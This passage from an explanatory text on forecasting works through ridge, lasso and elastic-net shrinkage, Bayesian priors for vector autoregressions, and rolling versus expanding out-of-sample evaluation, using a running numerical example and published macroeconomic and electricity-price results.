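Ordinary ridge therefore relies on the weak directions holding little of the signal, which they may not. For example, the spread between long-term and short-term interest rates is a standard predictor, but ridge suppresses it when the forecaster enters the two rates separately. The forecaster can avoid this by entering the spread as its own predictor, scaled to unit variance.

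The penalty can also help more than the calculation suggests, because new months may not resemble the old ones. Suppose a change in monetary policy raises the variance of the difference from 0.05 to 0.5. The OLS forecast error from that direction then grows tenfold, because the same poorly estimated coefficient multiplies larger movements. The variance part of the ridge error also grows tenfold, but it starts at only a ninth of the OLS error.

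### Worse in sample, better out of sample

Any positive penalty lowers the in-sample fit, which OLS maximises. In a direction with variance d, where the OLS estimate is a and ridge keeps the share s, the training error rises by

d × (1 − s)² × a²

The loss of in-sample fit relative to OLS is zero only if the penalty λ is zero or the OLS estimate is already zero. Raising λ reduces the shrinkage factor s in every direction, so in-sample fit declines steadily.

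The out-of-sample half is less obvious, because the penalty adds bias as well as reducing variance. In the running example, if ridge takes a small first step away from OLS and keeps 99% of each coefficient, variance falls from V to 0.99²V, a reduction of 0.0033. Squared bias rises from zero to 0.01²B, or 0.000002. The reduction in variance is roughly proportional to the size of the step, while the increase in squared bias is proportional to the square of that size. A small enough step therefore reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias, however large the true coefficients are.

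Hoerl and Kennard proved this in general form using derivatives. As the penalty rises from zero, the total variance of the coefficients begins to fall immediately, while the squared bias has zero slope at first, so some positive penalty must give a smaller expected squared error than OLS. They also showed that, in the notation used here, any positive penalty below σ²/(Tα²) guarantees this gain, where α is the largest true coefficient in any direction.

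Their theorem concerns the error of the coefficients, but a forecaster cares about the error of forecasts. The same range of penalties also reduces the average forecast error for months like those in the training window, because each direction's contribution to the error falls as the penalty rises within that range. The lecture notes *Kernel machines* prove the stronger result that, for a small enough penalty, ridge has a lower expected squared error than OLS for every combination of the coefficients, and therefore for a forecast at any predictor values that are not all zero.

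This is consistent with the Gauss–Markov theorem, the classical argument for OLS. Under the theorem, OLS has the smallest variance of all linear unbiased estimators if the noise is uncorrelated and has constant variance. The theorem does not cover ridge, which is biased, and *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) notes that it does not show that OLS has the smallest mean squared error. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that the error is all variance without a penalty and all bias with an infinite one.

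Hoerl and Kennard give another reason to distrust the size of OLS coefficients. Each coefficient is right on average, but the sum of their squares is too large on average, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel once squared. In the running example, the squared OLS coefficients sum to 0.187 on average, more than nine times the true sum of 0.02.

### Ridge in the running example

With a common share s, the expected squared error on new outcomes is

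1 + (1 − s)²B + s²V

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best share:

s = B/(B + V) = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.167) = 0.107

The penalty that produces it is V/B, or 8.3. In-sample R² is s(2 − s) times its OLS value, because training error rises by (1 − s)² times the variation OLS explained. As before, the R² figures are ratios of expected values for a fixed design, measured against the zero forecast.

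| Share kept, s | Penalty, λ | Squared bias | Variance | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (OLS) | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 18.3% | −14.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 13.7% | −2.6% |
| 0.107 (best) | 8.3 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 3.7% | +0.2% |
| 0 (zero forecast) | infinite | 0.020 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The best ridge forecast shrinks every estimated coefficient by nearly 90%. Its in-sample R² is about a fifth of the OLS figure, but it is the only forecast in the table that beats the zero forecast. Most of its improvement on OLS comes from discarding noise, and the zero forecast, which ignores the predictors, achieves nearly all of that improvement. The predictors contribute the small remainder. Knowing the coefficients exactly would reduce the squared error by 0.02, and ridge obtains the share s of that reduction, or about 0.002.

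Setting the penalty too low reduces out-of-sample accuracy more than setting it too high. The out-of-sample R² is 0.16% at twice the best penalty but only 0.07% at half the best penalty. It turns negative below a penalty of about 3.7 and falls to −14.4% as the penalty shrinks further. A penalty that is far too large can at worst reduce the R² to zero.

Ten times as much data, or ten times as much signal, changes the picture:

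| | Base case | T = 1,200 | B = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best share, s | 0.107 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Best penalty, λ | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| In-sample R², OLS | 18.3% | 3.6% | 30.6% |
| In-sample R², best ridge | 3.7% | 2.9% | 24.2% |
| Out-of-sample R², OLS | −14.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Out-of-sample R², best ridge | 0.2% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| Out-of-sample R², true coefficients | 2.0% | 2.0% | 16.7% |

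The best share is the same in the last two columns because it depends only on the ratio of B to V. In both columns, OLS now beats the zero forecast, and ridge beats OLS by less than before. Even with a hundred years of monthly data from an unchanging process, it would still be best to keep only a little over half of each OLS coefficient, and doing so would achieve about half of the attainable 2%.

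The fixed design overstates the accuracy of OLS more than that of ridge. With new, normally distributed predictor values, OLS drops to the −17.8% calculated earlier, while the best ridge forecast stays at about 0.2%. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) explains part of this difference. Treating the predictors as random never reduces the bias component of ridge's prediction error, but it can reduce the variance component, which it cannot do for OLS.

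The gain is also an average over predictor values. At a penalty of 8.3 there is one combination of the 20 predictors for which OLS does better, namely the one whose weights are proportional to the true coefficients. The expected squared error of the OLS coefficient on that combination is 0.008, against 0.016 for ridge, which shrinks away most of the genuine signal. In each of the other 19 directions there is nothing to find, and ridge cuts the error from 0.008 to 0.0001. If a single predictor carried the whole 0.02, ridge would estimate that predictor's coefficient worse than OLS does and the 19 others much better. The total would be unchanged, because ridge takes no advantage of a signal concentrated in a few predictors. (The lasso, which can set coefficients to exactly zero, tries to.)

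### The best penalty depends on what the forecaster does not know

The forecaster cannot calculate V/B directly, because B is the sum of the squared true coefficients, which are unknown. Hoerl and Kennard recognised that the best penalty moves towards zero as the true coefficients grow, so no single positive penalty is guaranteed to beat OLS for coefficients of every size. They answered that coefficients are never unlimited in practice, and that someone who knows the application can usually find a penalty that helps.

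More data of the usual kind would not remove the problem. Montiel Olea and colleagues study coefficients that are about as large as their own sampling errors, the case where the choice of penalty matters most. In a large sample, the forecaster can then estimate the noise accurately, but the estimates of the coefficients are too imprecise, relative to the coefficients' size, to determine the best penalty. They propose assuming either an average size for the coefficients or an upper limit on it. If a forecaster in the running example assumes only that B is at most 0.05, so that the predictors explain less than 5% of the variation, their worst-case rule gives a penalty of 3.3. With the true B at 0.02, the out-of-sample R² is then −0.07%, slightly below zero but far better than with OLS.

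At the other extreme, if the predictors are useless, B is zero and the best penalty is infinite. Guo and colleagues likewise prove that, in models where the numbers of predictors and observations grow together, the best ridge forecast is the historical mean when all the true slopes are zero.

Can a forecaster beat OLS without knowing anything about the size of the coefficients? Charles Stein had shown in the 1950s that this is possible, and in 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula. Their problem was to estimate p unknown means from one noisy measurement of each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. The natural estimate of each mean is its own measurement, and the expected sum of squared errors is then p. James and Stein multiply all the measurements by

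1 − (p − 2)/(sum of squared measurements)

With three or more means, the expected sum of squared errors is then below p whatever the true means are. It is 2 when the true means are all zero, and rises gradually towards p as they move away from zero. With one or two means, no estimator can improve on the measurements for all values of the true means.

The formula works because the sum of squared measurements helps indicate how much to shrink the estimates. If the sum is not much larger than p, noise alone could account for it, and the factor is small. If the sum is very large, most of it must be signal, and the factor is close to 1. The guarantee applies only to the total error, so the estimate of any particular mean may get worse.

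The 20 OLS coefficients of the running example fit this setting exactly if the noise is normal. Each is an independent measurement of its true value, with variance 1/120. For these numbers, James and Stein's formula for the expected error gives an out-of-sample R² of −1.3%. This closes most of the gap between OLS at −14.4% and the best possible shrinkage at +0.2%, without requiring B to be known. The R² is still negative because the shrinkage factor is estimated from the same 120 months. In some samples the factor is negative, which reverses the sign of every coefficient. Replacing negative factors with zero reduces the error further.

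James–Stein shrinks every coefficient by the same factor, which is a disadvantage when some directions are measured much better than others. Hastie simulates 100 observations of 54 predictors that together explain 77% of the variation in the target, a very strong signal by the standards of economic forecasting. The OLS estimates are erratic, and ridge with a well-chosen penalty comes much closer to the true coefficients. James–Stein does poorly on the same data. Shrinkage can help even when the signal is strong, because estimating 54 coefficients from 100 observations leaves a great deal of variance to remove. Hastie expects the largest gains where there are many predictors per observation or little signal relative to the noise, and both are usually true of monthly stock-return forecasts.

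### Effective degrees of freedom

The previous section's formula for the gap between test and training error applies to ridge as well as OLS, with effective degrees of freedom in place of the number of coefficients. For ridge these are the sum of the shares kept:

effective degrees of freedom = Σ d/(d + λ)

The sum runs over the p directions, and an unpenalised intercept adds 1. Without a penalty, every share is 1 and the sum is p. At the best penalty in the running example, the sum is 20 × 0.107, or about 2.1, so a ridge regression on 20 predictors responds to noise in the training outcomes about as much as an OLS regression on two.

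The expected test error should therefore exceed the expected training error by 2 × 2.1/120, or 0.036. Direct calculation gives the same gap, with an expected error of 1.018 on new outcomes and 0.982 on the training data. Under OLS the gap was 0.333. Mallows' Cp extends to penalised models in the same way, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes a related estimate of prediction error that analysts can minimise to choose the penalty.

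The number of predictors can therefore be a misleading measure of a model's complexity. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a regression on 1,000 predictors with a penalty of a billion has about one effective degree of freedom, while an unpenalised regression on 15 predictors has 16, including the intercept. To forecast stock returns, they build 12,000 features from 15 variables and fit them to only 12 months of data at a time. When they choose the penalty from the data, the median number of effective degrees of freedom is 2.5.

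The formula for effective degrees of freedom assumes that the forecaster fixed the penalty in advance. If the same data also determine λ, the fitted values respond to the noise through that choice too, and the sum of shares understates the response. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, add that effective degrees of freedom describe one fitted function, not the range of functions a model could fit, and that they are calculated only from in-sample data. Removing the penalty can raise a ridge model's effective degrees of freedom from 2.1 to 20. The measure also does not indicate bias, because it does not depend on the size of the true coefficients.

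### Stable forecasts can be badly biased

Practitioners often say that regularisation makes a model more stable, which in the decomposition means lower variance. The coefficients and forecasts change less when the forecaster refits the model on different data. Suppose two forecasters in the running example use separate 120-month samples to forecast the same month. The gap between their OLS forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.58, four times the standard deviation of the predictable part of the target (0.14). At the best penalty, the gap between their ridge forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.06. When a single forecaster moves the 120-month window forward by one month, the OLS forecast for given predictor values typically changes by about 0.05 and the ridge forecast by about 0.006.

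Large changes in the coefficients between refits are a warning sign, because an unchanged relation should give similar coefficients each time. Small changes are much weaker evidence that a forecast is good, since a forecast that is always zero never changes. The variance of a ridge forecast depends on the penalty, the predictors and the noise, but not on the true coefficients. If the squared coefficients in the running example summed to 1 instead of 0.02, the predictors would account for half of the variation in the target. With the penalty left at 8.3, the ridge forecasts would be as stable as before, but their out-of-sample R² would be 10%, compared with 42% for OLS.

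This mistake is easy to make with slow-moving targets. Suppose the unemployment rate behaves like a random walk, so that the true slope on last month's rate is 1. It has averaged 5% over the training window and now stands at 8%. A ridge regression that keeps 90% of that slope forecasts 5 + 0.9 × 3, or 7.7%. While unemployment stays near 8%, the model keeps forecasting a fall of about 0.3 points a month, and refitting it on a slightly different window barely changes the error. The bias arises because the penalty pulls the slope towards zero, which is a poor value here. Ridge can shrink towards any value the forecaster chooses, as Montiel Olea and colleagues allow in their formulas, and choosing a slope of 1 would remove this bias.

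## Penalties, priors and shrinkage targets used for time series

A forecaster who shrinks the slope on last month's unemployment towards one instead of zero adds to the estimate a belief that unemployment behaves roughly like a random walk. Every penalty rests on a similar belief about which coefficients are likely to be small and what the forecast should fall back on when the data contain little evidence.

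### The belief behind a penalty

In Bayesian statistics the forecaster states the belief openly, as a prior: a probability distribution for the coefficients before seeing the data. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008) set out the link with penalties in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*. Suppose the noise is normal and each coefficient has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance v. The most probable coefficients, given the data, are then the ridge coefficients with penalty

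λ = σ²/(Tv)

In the running example the 20 squared coefficients average 0.001. Setting v to 0.001 gives a penalty of 1/(120 × 0.001), or 8.3, which is the best ridge penalty found earlier. Ridge therefore suits a forecaster who expects many small coefficients of similar size.

The lasso penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, which corresponds to a double-exponential prior with a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails than a normal distribution. It suits a forecaster who expects a few large coefficients and many close to zero.

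### How the lasso and elastic net shrink

The lasso picks the coefficients that minimise

(1/T) × Σ (yₜ₊₁ − b₁x₁ₜ − … − bₚxₚₜ)² + λ × (|b₁| + … + |bₚ|)

For uncorrelated predictors with variance 1, the solution depends only on each OLS estimate, a:

- if a is above λ/2, the lasso estimate is a − λ/2;
- if a is below −λ/2, it is a + λ/2;
- otherwise it is zero.

The lasso sets some coefficients exactly to zero because its penalty rises by λ per unit as soon as a coefficient moves away from zero. If a small move reduces the training error by less than it adds to the penalty, the coefficient stays at zero. The ridge penalty on a tiny coefficient is negligible, so ridge always moves the coefficient at least slightly if that reduces the training error.

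The elastic net mixes the two penalties. Uniejewski (2024), in *Regularization for electricity price forecasting*, writes its charge on each coefficient as

λ × (α|b| + (1 − α)b²)

where α runs from 0 (ridge) to 1 (lasso). With uncorrelated predictors, the elastic net first moves the OLS estimate towards zero by λα/2, stopping at zero, and then divides the result by 1 + λ(1 − α). At a penalty of 0.2, three OLS estimates become:

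| OLS | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| −0.05 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Whether thresholding improves forecasts depends on how the signal is distributed and how strong it is. The next table gives out-of-sample R² in the running example, assuming normal noise and the best possible penalty for each method.

| Sum of squared true coefficients | Signal lies in | Best ridge | Best lasso |
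|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | all 20 equally | 0.21% | 0.00% |
| 0.02 | one predictor | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| 0.2 | all 20 equally | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| 0.2 | one predictor | 9.1% | 13.8% |

With the stronger signal, the lasso performs clearly better when the signal comes from one predictor and worse when it is spread across all 20. With the weaker signal, the lasso does not perform better even when only one predictor matters, because that predictor's coefficient is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero and a high threshold often removes it.

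The lasso that forecasts best also keeps some useless predictors, on average about three of the 19 in the last row of the table. A higher penalty would remove them, but it would also shrink the useful predictor's coefficient more.

### Unstable choices among correlated lags

Successive lags of an economic series are often nearly interchangeable. Suppose two lags each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.95, and their average products with the target over 120 months are 0.30 and 0.28. At a penalty of 0.2, the lasso gives the first lag a coefficient of 0.20 and drops the second. If the averages were swapped, it would keep the second lag instead. The gap of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.03, so the lasso's choice between the two lags is largely due to chance.

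Ridge gives the two lags coefficients of 0.17 and 0.09, because its penalty, a sum of squares, is smaller when similar predictors share the weight. The elastic net also keeps both lags in this case, at 0.18 and 0.05. The lasso penalty does little to encourage this sharing, since moving weight from one positive coefficient to the other leaves the sum of absolute values unchanged.

An arbitrary choice of lag need not make the forecast worse, because the discarded lag contains nearly the same information. De Mol and colleagues compared ridge, lasso and principal components regression (OLS on the few combinations of predictors that vary most) on a standard large panel of US macroeconomic series. The three methods produced highly correlated forecasts with similar mean squared errors over a range of penalties, although the lasso used only a few variables. They warn that small changes in such data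 can change which variables the lasso selects, so its selection is no easier to interpret economically than ridge.

### Lasso with persistent predictors

Persistent predictors create a different problem, because the appropriate penalty depends on the scale of the predictor. A stationary predictor has a stable variance, while the sample variance of a random walk grows with the length of the sample. *On LASSO for Predictive Regression* (Lee, Shi and Gao, 2018) shows that a penalty of the usual size for stationary predictors is too weak, in large samples, to remove irrelevant random walks, and that one strong enough to remove them distorts the coefficients of the stationary predictors.

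Most software standardises the predictors first, which amounts to multiplying each coefficient's penalty by that predictor's standard deviation. This penalises the coefficients on random walks far more heavily, and it fails for cointegrated predictors, which wander individually but keep a stable relation to each other. Log dividends and log share prices are the usual example. If returns depend on the gap between them, the two coefficients must be equal and opposite. The lasso penalises each coefficient separately, and if it drops dividends, the forecast drifts with the level of share prices.

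The adaptive lasso penalises coefficients more heavily when their OLS estimates are small. Lee and colleagues prove that, in large samples, it correctly separates relevant from irrelevant predictors among stationary series and random walks that are not cointegrated, but it can retain some irrelevant members of cointegrated groups. Because the first run always breaks the cointegration within such a group, a second run on the retained predictors removes the remaining irrelevant ones. When they forecast S&P 500 returns from 12 of Welch and Goyal's predictors, the adaptive versions were more accurate than the ordinary lasso.

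Mei and Shi (2022) are more favourable to the standardised lasso in *On LASSO for High Dimensional Predictive Regression*. They show that if the forecaster standardises the predictors, the lasso's estimates converge to the true coefficients even with more predictors than observations and a mixture of stationary, random-walk and cointegrated series. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues require a method both to estimate the coefficients accurately and to discard irrelevant predictors, which is more than a forecaster strictly needs.

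### Shrinking towards a random walk

Forecasters who model the levels of persistent series can build the persistence into the shrinkage target. The standard way to do this is with the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman developed in the 1980s, both alone and with Thomas Doan and Christopher Sims. They worked on vector autoregressions, in which each variable has its own regression on past values of all the variables.

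Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) give its formula in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*. In the equation for variable i, the coefficient on variable j from k periods ago has

prior mean = 1 if j = i and k = 1, and 0 otherwise

prior variance = τ²/k² for the variable's own lags, and ϑ × (τ²/k²) × (σᵢ²/σⱼ²) for lags of other variables

The tightness τ sets how far the estimates can move from the prior means. When τ is zero, every equation is a random walk with drift, and as τ goes to infinity, the estimates approach OLS. Dividing by k² expresses the belief that older lags matter less. The ratio σᵢ²/σⱼ² adjusts for the variables' different scales, and ϑ, between 0 and 1, allows tighter shrinkage on other variables' lags than on a variable's own. For a series that returns quickly to its average, the forecaster sets the prior mean of the coefficient on its own first lag to 0.

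This is ridge with a separate target m and penalty for each coefficient:

(1/T) × Σ (actual − fitted)² + Σ λⱼ(bⱼ − mⱼ)², with λⱼ = σ²/(T × prior variance of bⱼ)

A variable's own twelfth lag therefore carries 144 times the penalty of its first. With a single predictor, the estimate is a weighted average of OLS and the target:

b = s × OLS estimate + (1 − s) × m

In the earlier unemployment example, the rate has averaged 5% and now stands at 8%. If OLS estimates the slope on last month's rate as 0.94, it forecasts 7.8%. Shrinking that estimate halfway to zero gives a slope of 0.47 and a forecast of 6.4%, while shrinking it halfway to one gives a slope of 0.97 and a forecast of 7.9%. Shrinking towards one, the random-walk target, also counteracts the tendency of OLS, described earlier, to underestimate persistence in short samples.

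Bańbura and colleagues impose the prior by adding artificial observations to the data and running OLS on the enlarged sample. For example, an extra row in which the outcome and its first lag both equal c and every other predictor is zero adds c²(1 − b)² to the sum of squared errors. This term penalises moving the first-lag coefficient b away from one.

### Why more variables need a tighter prior

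A prior that is sensible for 20 predictors is implausible for 100. If p uncorrelated predictors each have variance 1, and their coefficients have prior mean zero and variance v, the forecaster expects the predictors to explain pv of the target's variance together. Keeping v fixed therefore implies that the target becomes more predictable with every series added.

If the running example had 100 predictors with the same total signal of 0.02, the best ridge penalty would rise from 8.3 to 41.7, and the out-of-sample R² would be 0.05%. If the penalty stayed at 8.3, the R² would fall to −0.54%, because the forecast would contain five times as much estimation error as in the original example.

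This suggests that additional variables only do harm, and in that example they do, since they bring no new signal. Macroeconomic series differ because they move together. If every pair of 20 standardised series has a correlation of 0.5, their common movement has a variance of 10.5 and each of the other 19 directions a variance of 0.5. With 100 such series, the variance of the common movement rises to 50.5 while the others stay at 0.5. The shares that ridge keeps are then:

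| Series | Penalty | Common movement | Other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.3 | 56% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 41.7 | 55% | 1.2% |

The stronger penalty barely changes the common movement and removes most of the movement specific to individual series. De Mol and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Ridge forecasts approach the best linear forecast as the number of series and the sample length both grow, provided that the forecaster raises the penalty with the number of series and most series are informative about the target.

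Ridge thus behaves much like principal components regression, which keeps the leading directions unshrunk and drops the rest. *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings* (2025) compares the two methods across 127 monthly US series from 1980 to 2023. It derives the prediction that principal components regression improves relative to ridge as the number of observations per series falls.

### Averaging forecasts

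Averaging forecasts is also a form of shrinkage. Suppose a forecaster in the running example runs 20 separate regressions, one for each predictor, and averages the 20 forecasts with equal weights. Because the predictors are uncorrelated, each separate coefficient equals its OLS value in the joint regression, and averaging multiplies it by 1/20. This matches ridge with a share of 0.05. The out-of-sample R² is 0.15%, close to the best attainable by ridge, and the forecaster does not have to choose a penalty.

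Stock and Watson show in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* that several procedures share a single shrinkage formula when predictors are uncorrelated. These include Bayesian model averaging, keeping only statistically significant predictors, and bagging, which averages forecasts from models fitted to resampled data.

Equal weights are a shrinkage target for a forecaster who might otherwise estimate the weights for combining forecasts. If two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2, the ideal weights give a mean squared error of 0.545 and equal weights give 0.550. Estimating the weights from 120 months of data adds about 0.0045, which cancels the advantage of the ideal weights. If the forecasts are closer in quality, or share part of their error as economic forecasts usually do, equal weights are more accurate than estimated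 ones. Forecasters can also combine forecasts from one model fitted to training windows of different lengths, as the review *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) describes.

### Macroeconomic evidence

Bańbura and colleagues make an unusually direct comparison of regularised, unregularised and naive forecasts of US employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate, the central bank's main interest rate, from 1971 to 2003. Each model has 13 monthly lags of every variable, and they re-estimate it on the latest ten years of data. They set the tightness, τ, of each Bayesian model so that it fits the 1960s as closely as a three-variable OLS model did. This gave a τ of 0.262 with seven variables and 0.035 with 131, so the penalty on each coefficient was 56 times as strong in the larger model.

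The figures below are mean squared errors divided by those of a random walk with drift, so a value below 1 means the model forecast more accurately than the random walk.

| Target and horizon | 7 variables, OLS | 7 variables, OLS, fewer lags | 7 variables, Minnesota prior | 131 variables, Minnesota prior | 131 variables, added prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month | 7.56 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
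| Consumer prices, 1 month | 5.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 month | 6.39 | 1.21 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Employment, 12 months | 22.3 | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Consumer prices, 12 months | 21.0 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months | 47.1 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.93 | 0.92 |

The seven-variable OLS model estimates 92 coefficients per equation from about 120 months of data and forecasts very poorly. Restricting the model in any reasonable way gives most of the improvement. With seven variables, using an information criterion to choose a shorter lag length does nearly as well as the Minnesota prior, and better at 12 months. The prior's main advantage is that it makes it possible to estimate the 131-variable model, for which OLS would have more coefficients than observations, but a 20-variable model achieves most of the gain, with a ratio of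 0.54 for employment at one month.

The last column shows how much the shrinkage target matters. The model there has an additional prior that shrinks the sum of each variable's own lag coefficients towards one and the corresponding sums for other variables towards zero. This pulls the system towards one in which only past changes matter, not past levels. The prior hardly makes a difference at one month, but at 12 months it halves the error for the federal funds rate, from nearly twice that of the random walk to slightly below it.

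The benchmark makes the price forecasts look better than they are. It amounts to forecasting average past inflation, and inflation was persistent in those decades, so a model could beat the benchmark just by using recent inflation.

More recent studies apply a wider range of methods to similar data. In 2021, Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues found that models with many predictors forecast US inflation more accurately than standard benchmarks, and that random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best. According to *Predictive economics* (2025), Philippe Goulet Coulombe and colleagues reported in 2022 that tree-based methods and neural networks outperformed classical models, particularly at long horizons and near turning points.

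Chi and colleagues separate the contributions of shrinkage and non-linearity. They forecast quantiles of the monthly change in US unemployment from 130 predictors, choosing the settings on 1980–1999 data and testing them from 2000 onwards. The 95th quantile, for example, is the change that unemployment should exceed only 5% of the time. The table gives the average loss of their linear model on the test data, relative to that of using quantiles of past changes without the predictors. The shrunk version's fitted values vary about a fifth as much as the unshrunk version's, a ratio within the range that performed best in the earlier period.

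| Quantile of unemployment change | Shrunk | Unshrunk | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.94 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 50th (median) | 0.93 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 95th | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.00 |

Without shrinkage, adding the 130 predictors makes every forecast in the table worse. The largest gain with shrinkage is in forecasting the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment. The 7% gain for the median is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

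Allowing non-linear relations added almost nothing at one month or one year. This conflicts with the 2021 and 2022 findings, perhaps because the targets and methods differed. A neural network with a carefully chosen penalty can end up close to a linear model, and a penalised linear model is a harder benchmark to beat than a classical one.

Chi and colleagues used revised data, whereas *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) uses the original data releases to examine whether ridge, lasso, elastic net, random forests or a neural network could have detected the 2021 rise in inflation.

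### Electricity prices

Day-ahead electricity markets offer far more data and a much stronger signal. Uniejewski forecast German and Spanish prices for each hour of the next day, from the end of 2016 to the end of 2021, re-estimating every model daily on the previous 728 days. A small model used a few past prices, forecasts of demand and renewable generation, and the day of the week. A large model used hourly prices from three earlier days and hourly forecasts for two days. The errors below are root mean squared errors in euros per megawatt-hour.

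| Market and model | Predictors | OLS | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, small | 17 | 13.55 | 13.70 | 13.91 | 13.87 |
| Germany, large | 277 | 12.65 | 12.02 | 11.94 | 11.96 |
| Spain, small | 16 | 9.78 | 9.83 | 9.81 | 9.79 |
| Spain, large | 229 | 10.35 | 9.39 | 9.39 | 9.32 |

The small models have more than 40 observations per coefficient, and regularisation makes their forecasts slightly less accurate. The large models have about three observations per coefficient, and the lasso reduces their mean squared error relative to OLS by 11% in Germany and 18% in Spain. In Spain the additional predictors improve the forecasts only with a penalty, since under OLS the large model does worse than the small one. These results do not show how much any of the models improves on a naive forecast such as the previous day's price.

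For the large models, choosing the penalty strength badly affects the error far more than the choice of penalty does. The table's results use cross-validation, which selects the strength that gives the best predictions on held-out parts of the training data. When Uniejewski instead used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each coefficient it includes, the lasso's error in the large German model rose from 11.94 to 17.74, far above OLS's.

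### Sparse or dense?

A sparse model gives most predictors a coefficient of exactly zero, while a dense one gives all of them small coefficients. Economists disagree about which describes their data better. *Inference for High-Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models* (2012) argues for sparsity on the grounds that a researcher may reasonably believe a few factors predict an outcome well without knowing which ones. The argument requires only that omitting the other factors reduces accuracy only slightly, so their coefficients need not be exactly zero. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) adds that researchers have traditionally limited the number of variables by hand, and that using the data to guide the choice is an improvement. It also repeats a warning from the statistical literature that the lasso works poorly if the true model is not sparse.

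Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri tested the assumption of sparsity in a 2021 paper subtitled "The Illusion of Sparsity". Their prior lets them estimate from the data both how many predictors enter the model and how strongly to shrink their coefficients. In five of six economic applications the result was not sparse. *Large-Scale Dynamic Predictive Regressions* (2018) cites an earlier version, in which the probability was spread over many models rather than concentrated on a single sparse one. The 2018 paper proposes dividing the predictors into groups with a common economic meaning, forecasting from each group and combining the forecasts, which avoids assuming sparsity. Chi and colleagues chose a ridge-type penalty because they saw neither strong theory nor evidence in favour of sparse forecasting models.

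*The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) replies that the finding is sensitive to the prior for the coefficients. The running example suggests why this sensitivity is hard to avoid when the signal is weak. If one predictor accounts for the whole signal of 0.02, its true coefficient is 1.5 standard errors from zero, while the largest of the estimates for the 19 useless predictors is more than 2.1 standard errors from zero about half the time. Such a sample can barely distinguish one useful predictor from 20 weak ones, so the answer depends largely on the prior.

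Whether the best regression is sparse or dense also depends on how the forecaster defines the predictors. If a single business-cycle factor drives both the target and 100 economic series, the best regression on those series is dense because each one helps to measure the factor, but a regression on their principal components needs only one coefficient.

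## How rolling and expanding evaluation works

A forecaster who cannot tell from theory whether ridge, the lasso or a random walk suits the data can test all three on past data. The forecaster picks a past date, fits each model to the data available then, forecasts the next value and compares the forecast with the outcome. Repeating this at many dates gives each method a track record.

### The procedure

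1. Choose the first forecast origin, leaving enough earlier data to train the model.
2. Take the training window that ends at the origin, and drop any row whose outcome was not yet available.
3. From that window alone, calculate the mean and standard deviation of each predictor, select any variables and choose the penalty λ.
4. Fit the model to the whole window.
5. Standardise the newest predictor values with the means and standard deviations from step 3, and make the forecast.
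6. Record the forecast error, and the error of the benchmark for the same date.
7. Move the origin forward one period and repeat from step 2 until the data run out.
8. Average the squared errors over all the origins.

*The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) calls this rolling-origin evaluation, whether the training window rolls or expands. As the origin moves forward, a rolling window drops its oldest data, while an expanding window keeps everything. The example below shows both versions with 20 years of monthly outcomes, from January 2006 to December 2025, and a first window of 120 months.

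| Forecast made at the end of | Month forecast | Rolling window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | January 2016 | January 2006 – December 2015 | January 2006 – December 2015 |
| January 2016 | February 2016 | February 2006 – January 2016 | January 2006 – January 2016 |
| December 2020 | January 2021 | January 2011 – December 2020 | January 2006 – December 2020 |
| November 2025 | December 2025 | December 2015 – November 2025 | January 2006 – November 2025 |

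Each version produces 120 forecasts. The dates refer to outcomes, and the predictors come from one month earlier.

The rolling and expanding averages measure different things. Suppose the running example had generated these data, with normally distributed predictors. Every rolling OLS forecast then has an expected squared error of 1.202, so the rolling average estimates the error of OLS trained on 120 months. For the expanding forecasts, the expected squared error falls from 1.202 to 1.092 as the window grows to 239 months. Their average, 1.133, is the expected squared error over the decade as data accumulated. It overstates the expected squared error of the next forecast, which uses all 240 months and has a value of 1.091. If the coefficients drift, old data may make forecasts less accurate, which makes the window length harder to choose.

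Step 4 does not have to happen at every origin. Ridge takes almost no time to refit, but large machine-learning models can require a lot of computation. Zanotti combined such models to forecast retail sales in two large datasets, one daily and one weekly, and varied how often they were refitted. Even when the models were not refitted during the test year, point forecast error rose by less than 2% in the daily data and 3% in the weekly data. Zanotti suggests that these sales patterns were fairly stable, so the result may not carry over to a series with sudden breaks.

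### Choosing the penalty at each origin

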